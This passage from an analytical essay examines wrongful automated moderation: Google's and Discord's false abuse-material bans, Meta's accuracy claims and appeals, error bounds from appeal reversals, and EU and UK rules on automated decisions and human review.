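Durán's question about systematic error has a clear answer here, because Hill found a second father, in Houston, who had also taken photographs for a doctor, lost his account and been investigated by police, who found no crime. Two cases are too few to give an error rate, but they show that any test of such a system should include photographs parents take for a doctor. As with NarxCare, there was no ground for trusting the system when suspicious-looking data had an innocent explanation.

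Google's report to the authorities is easier to defend than its ban. American law requires a company to report apparent abuse material once it knows of it, and the police, unlike Google, could ask for the medical records. Their investigation was frightening and intrusive, but it gathered the relevant facts and reached the right answer. No law required Google to keep the account closed afterwards. Whoever hears an appeal must be able to change the decision when new facts arrive, and Google's process failed to do this even though people ran part of it.

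### Banning people over chessboards

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts from May to July 2026, according to *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026). The pictures that triggered the bans included chessboards and the grid of items that a player carries in the game Minecraft. One user reported a permanent suspension for child sexual abuse material after posting a Minecraft screenshot. The problem got the company's attention after about 200 users lost their accounts in a single weekend, according to *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026).

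The system that misfired compares uploads with known harmful material, so it has no category of "abuse" to misunderstand, although many of these users blamed AI. Such comparisons can produce false matches. For example, a simple perceptual hash shrinks a picture to 8 by 8 cells and records whether each cell is lighter or darker than average, as 64 ones and zeros. Two pictures match if they differ in only a few places. Most photographs have distinctive patterns at this size, but evenly spaced grids look much alike. If the hash of one grid-like picture gets onto the list of known harmful material, thousands of harmless grids could match it. Discord may use a more sophisticated hash, and the cause may have been different.

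Discord's safety team is supposed to review matches before the company acts against an account, so a mistaken match should only have taken a reviewer a few seconds to dismiss. Instead, Discord banned users before the review, and a bug kept users banned when the review should have cleared their records. Discord has since restored the accounts. The same bad matches would have harmed hardly anyone if reviewers had seen them first. Without that review, even an excellent classifier would have banned every user whose picture it got wrong.

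Hash matching has a very good record, but that record comes from years of mostly ordinary photographs and a working review step, and the case is a warning against assuming it will hold in other conditions. Before turning such a system on, a platform can test it on harmless pictures with little detail, such as grids, blank screens and barcodes. Afterward, it can count how many different accounts match each entry on the list. If one entry suddenly matches hundreds of accounts, a person should review that entry before anyone loses an account.

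### Who counts Meta's mistakes

Meta says its newer AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people and finds 10% more violations, which is a reliabilist argument for handing over decisions. Earlier, in March 2026, Meta had said that its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the average reduction in mistakes is only 13%, the gains in other categories are probably much smaller, and some categories may have got worse.

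Like OpenAI's comparison of its old and new abuse detectors, these relative figures don't give the actual error rate, which matters to a user facing a ban. Meta's improvements would raise precision to 92% if 90% of the human reviewers' removals were correct, or to 98.4% if 98% were.

Meta's statements don't settle the bigger question of who decides what counts as a mistake. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), all at Meta, describe in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* how platforms usually measure quality. Experts re-judge a random sample of decisions, but they share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they are checking. If they all misread a rule in the same way, the mistake doesn't appear in the figures. A model trained on the experts' labels would also have an advantage over outside reviewers, because it has learned to agree with the experts who do the marking.

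A classifier can make fewer mistakes than human reviewers on the first decision but leave many more uncorrected after appeals, a difference that average accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose human reviewers wrongly remove 5% of 10,000 harmless posts, or 500. If every user appeals to a second reviewer whose errors are equally common but independent, 25 wrong removals remain. A classifier that makes 13% fewer mistakes wrongly removes only 435 posts at first, but if the same classifier reviews the appeals with no new information, it repeats its decisions and all 435 wrong removals remain. The real gap would be smaller, because human reviewers share some of the same errors and a second model could differ from the first.

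Users report that this already happens. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for deletion for alleged fraud, rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not request another review. In *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) draws on *New York Times* reporting and describes the rejection as automated. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations of bans and human review of appeals.

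Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases aren't evidence against the newer systems' first decisions, though they are still evidence about the appeals process. Constantin also writes that Meta planned to let AI handle appeals, while Meta's announcement said people would keep "a key role" in decisions such as appeals against disabled accounts. Both statements can be true if software rejects most appeals and people see only some of them, but most readers of the announcement would not have expected that.

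In another case, Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. Better image recognition cannot prevent such errors, because a classifier can be completely right about a picture while the platform punishes the wrong person. Rodney sent in identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees, but got her accounts back only when the newspaper intervened.

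In November 2026, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that some moderation teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, according to Dupré. One employee had tried to reach certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Employees also said that users now had more trouble getting moderation mistakes fixed. These few accounts don't measure how common mistakes are, but the employees are well placed to know whether anyone is there to answer an appeal, which Meta's accuracy figures don't cover.

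### Using appeals as evidence

People who appeal are not a fair sample of everyone a platform has punished, so the share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the overall error rate. Agarwal and colleagues show that successful appeals can still prove that a system is worse than its owner promised. Let R be the number of removals that the platform reversed on appeal, and ε the share of those reversals that did not really concede a mistake, for example because the platform restored a post as a favour. The number of wrong removals F must then satisfy

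F ≥ (1 − ε)R

This holds no matter who appeals, because uncontested mistakes can only make F larger. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals restored content that had been rightly removed.

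User reports give a similar check on missed violations. If the platform later confirms 140,000 violations it first left up, and all of its million removals were correct, its recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or about 88%. This assumes the million includes every relevant removal by any of the platform's systems.

The method can show that moderation is failing but not that it is working, because a platform that reverses few removals may make few mistakes or may just be refusing appeals. Automatically refusing appeals leaves wrongly punished users without a remedy. It also reduces R, which removes one of the few pieces of evidence that do not depend on the platform's own audits.

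### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users some of what supporters of the second view want. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not make it solely by automated means. The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so if software alone rejected their appeal, Meta would have broken this rule. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body.

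The DSA allows software to remove a post without human involvement, but requires a person to be involved in deciding the user's complaint if there is one. Requiring a person at that stage is sensible because the complaint can contain facts that weren't in the picture.

According to European Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite, users exercised these rights to contest about 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms overturned about 30% of them. Independent bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 and ruled against the platform in 52% of the cases they closed. Nearly 50 million reversals are too many to dismiss as rare accidents, although neither percentage is the error rate for moderation as a whole.

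Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, and the largest ones must break these down by language. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for the second half of 2025:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
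| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Almost everything people post on Facebook is allowed, so its accuracy rounds to 100% even though its automated systems miss nearly half of all violations. Its precision is 96%, which means that one automated removal in 25 is wrong. YouTube's two recall figures differ so much that they probably measure different things, and comparing platforms from this table would be risky.

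Part of the problem is that the rules don't say how to calculate accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could define it as the share of decisions that weren't overturned after a user complained. The platform could then improve its score by upholding fewer complaints. The DSA also doesn't require platforms to announce an error target in advance, so there is usually no target to compare the number of reversals with.

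Users who receive a statement of reasons can't rely on it to learn whether a person looked at the post. Trujillo and colleagues examined 630 million statements from eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their summary reports but marked no statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation but recorded them on the same day that the content appeared, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

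European data protection law also lets people refuse, with some exceptions, decisions made by software alone that affect their legal position or have a similarly serious effect on them. That might include closing an account that supports a business, but probably not removing a holiday photo. The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), though it has specific rules for areas such as credit.

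Britain regulates detection more directly. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom writes codes of practice that platforms can follow to meet their duties. Its code on illegal content recommends hash matching for abuse images on certain services, including file-sharing services at high risk. Under the code, these services should balance precision and recall appropriately and have people review an appropriate share of the matches. Before Ofcom recommends automated detection, it must consider how accurate, effective and free of bias the technology is. It can't use the codes to recommend automated detection for private communications, although it has a separate power to order the use of accredited technology against abuse material. In June 2025, Ofcom also proposed recommending tools that detect previously unknown abuse images.

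The British act requires an accessible complaints procedure and lets users complain about some uses of automated detection. It has no direct equivalent of the DSA's rule against deciding complaints by software alone. British data protection law partly fills this gap by letting people contest a significant automated decision and ask for human intervention.

Human review before a report to the police can affect the investigation. In 2021, in *United States v. Wilson*, a federal appeals court held that police had needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google had reported because of hash matches, without anyone at Google opening them first. Other American appeals courts have ruled differently in similar cases.

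### Matching the action to the evidence

Whether a classifier may decide a case alone should depend on the consequences of an error as well as on how difficult the case appears. A common proposal is to automate easy cases and leave hard ones to people. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a version in which the model decides easy cases quickly, and in hard ones gives reasons to help a human expert. But something has to sort the cases first. A match with known abuse material looks like the easiest case of all, yet Discord's system reported such matches for chessboards.

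A simple calculation shows how. Let c be the chance that a flag is correct, w the harm done by acting on a wrong one, and h the cost of having a person look first, including any harm that occurs during the wait. If the reviewer is always right, letting the classifier act alone is better when

(1 − c)w < h, or c > 1 − h/w

Suppose review costs 2 units. If a wrong blur does 1 unit of harm, review is never worth it. If a wrong removal does 20 units of harm and a wrong ban does 1,000, the classifier needs to be right more than 90% of the time to remove posts without review, and more than 99.8% of the time to ban users without it. These numbers are invented, but it is hard to dispute that a wrong ban does more harm than a wrong removal, and a wrong removal more than a wrong blur. The relevant accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on flags with similar scores, not its average across all flags.

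Some exceptions also follow from the formula. If a picture suggests that a child is in danger now, waiting can do great harm, so a temporary suspension followed by urgent review can be right even when c is modest. An easy appeal lowers w, because a wrongly removed post does less harm if it returns within an hour than if it never returns.

Someone who holds the second view will object that the formula weighs the loss of an innocent person's account against reviewers' wages. This objection has little force when the decision is to blur a picture, but a great deal when it is a ban, and the calculation should then set only the minimum. However good its record, a classifier can't determine from one picture whether the account holder uploaded it, or why, and those are the facts that the fathers and Athenia Rodney needed someone to consider.

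The table applies this to the usual actions. It describes what a careful platform should do, which is sometimes more than the law requires.

| Action | Harm if the flag is wrong | Evidence needed first | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort for review | Some wasted time, and missed abuse if the ranking is poor | Recall on the platform's own uploads, compared between groups of people | A person decides every case and also checks some unflagged pictures |
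| Blur | An extra click, and some embarrassment for the uploader | Precision on the platform's own uploads; flag rates for harmless pictures of women and men | None beforehand; a person can lift the blur if the uploader objects |
| Remove a post | Lost speech, income or health information | High precision at the scores that trigger removal; tests on the policy's exceptions, such as medical pictures | People decide doubtful cases and complaints, and audit a sample of removals |
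| Ban an account | Loss of contacts, files or a livelihood | Precision of the bans themselves, not just of the flags; evidence beyond one picture, including a check for hacking | A person decides before a permanent ban; a different person hears the appeal and can accept new documents |
| Report to the police | A criminal investigation of an innocent person | A confirmed match with known material, or a flag from a system tested on family and medical photographs | A trained reviewer opens the file before the report, except in emergencies; if police find no crime, a person reconsiders any ban |
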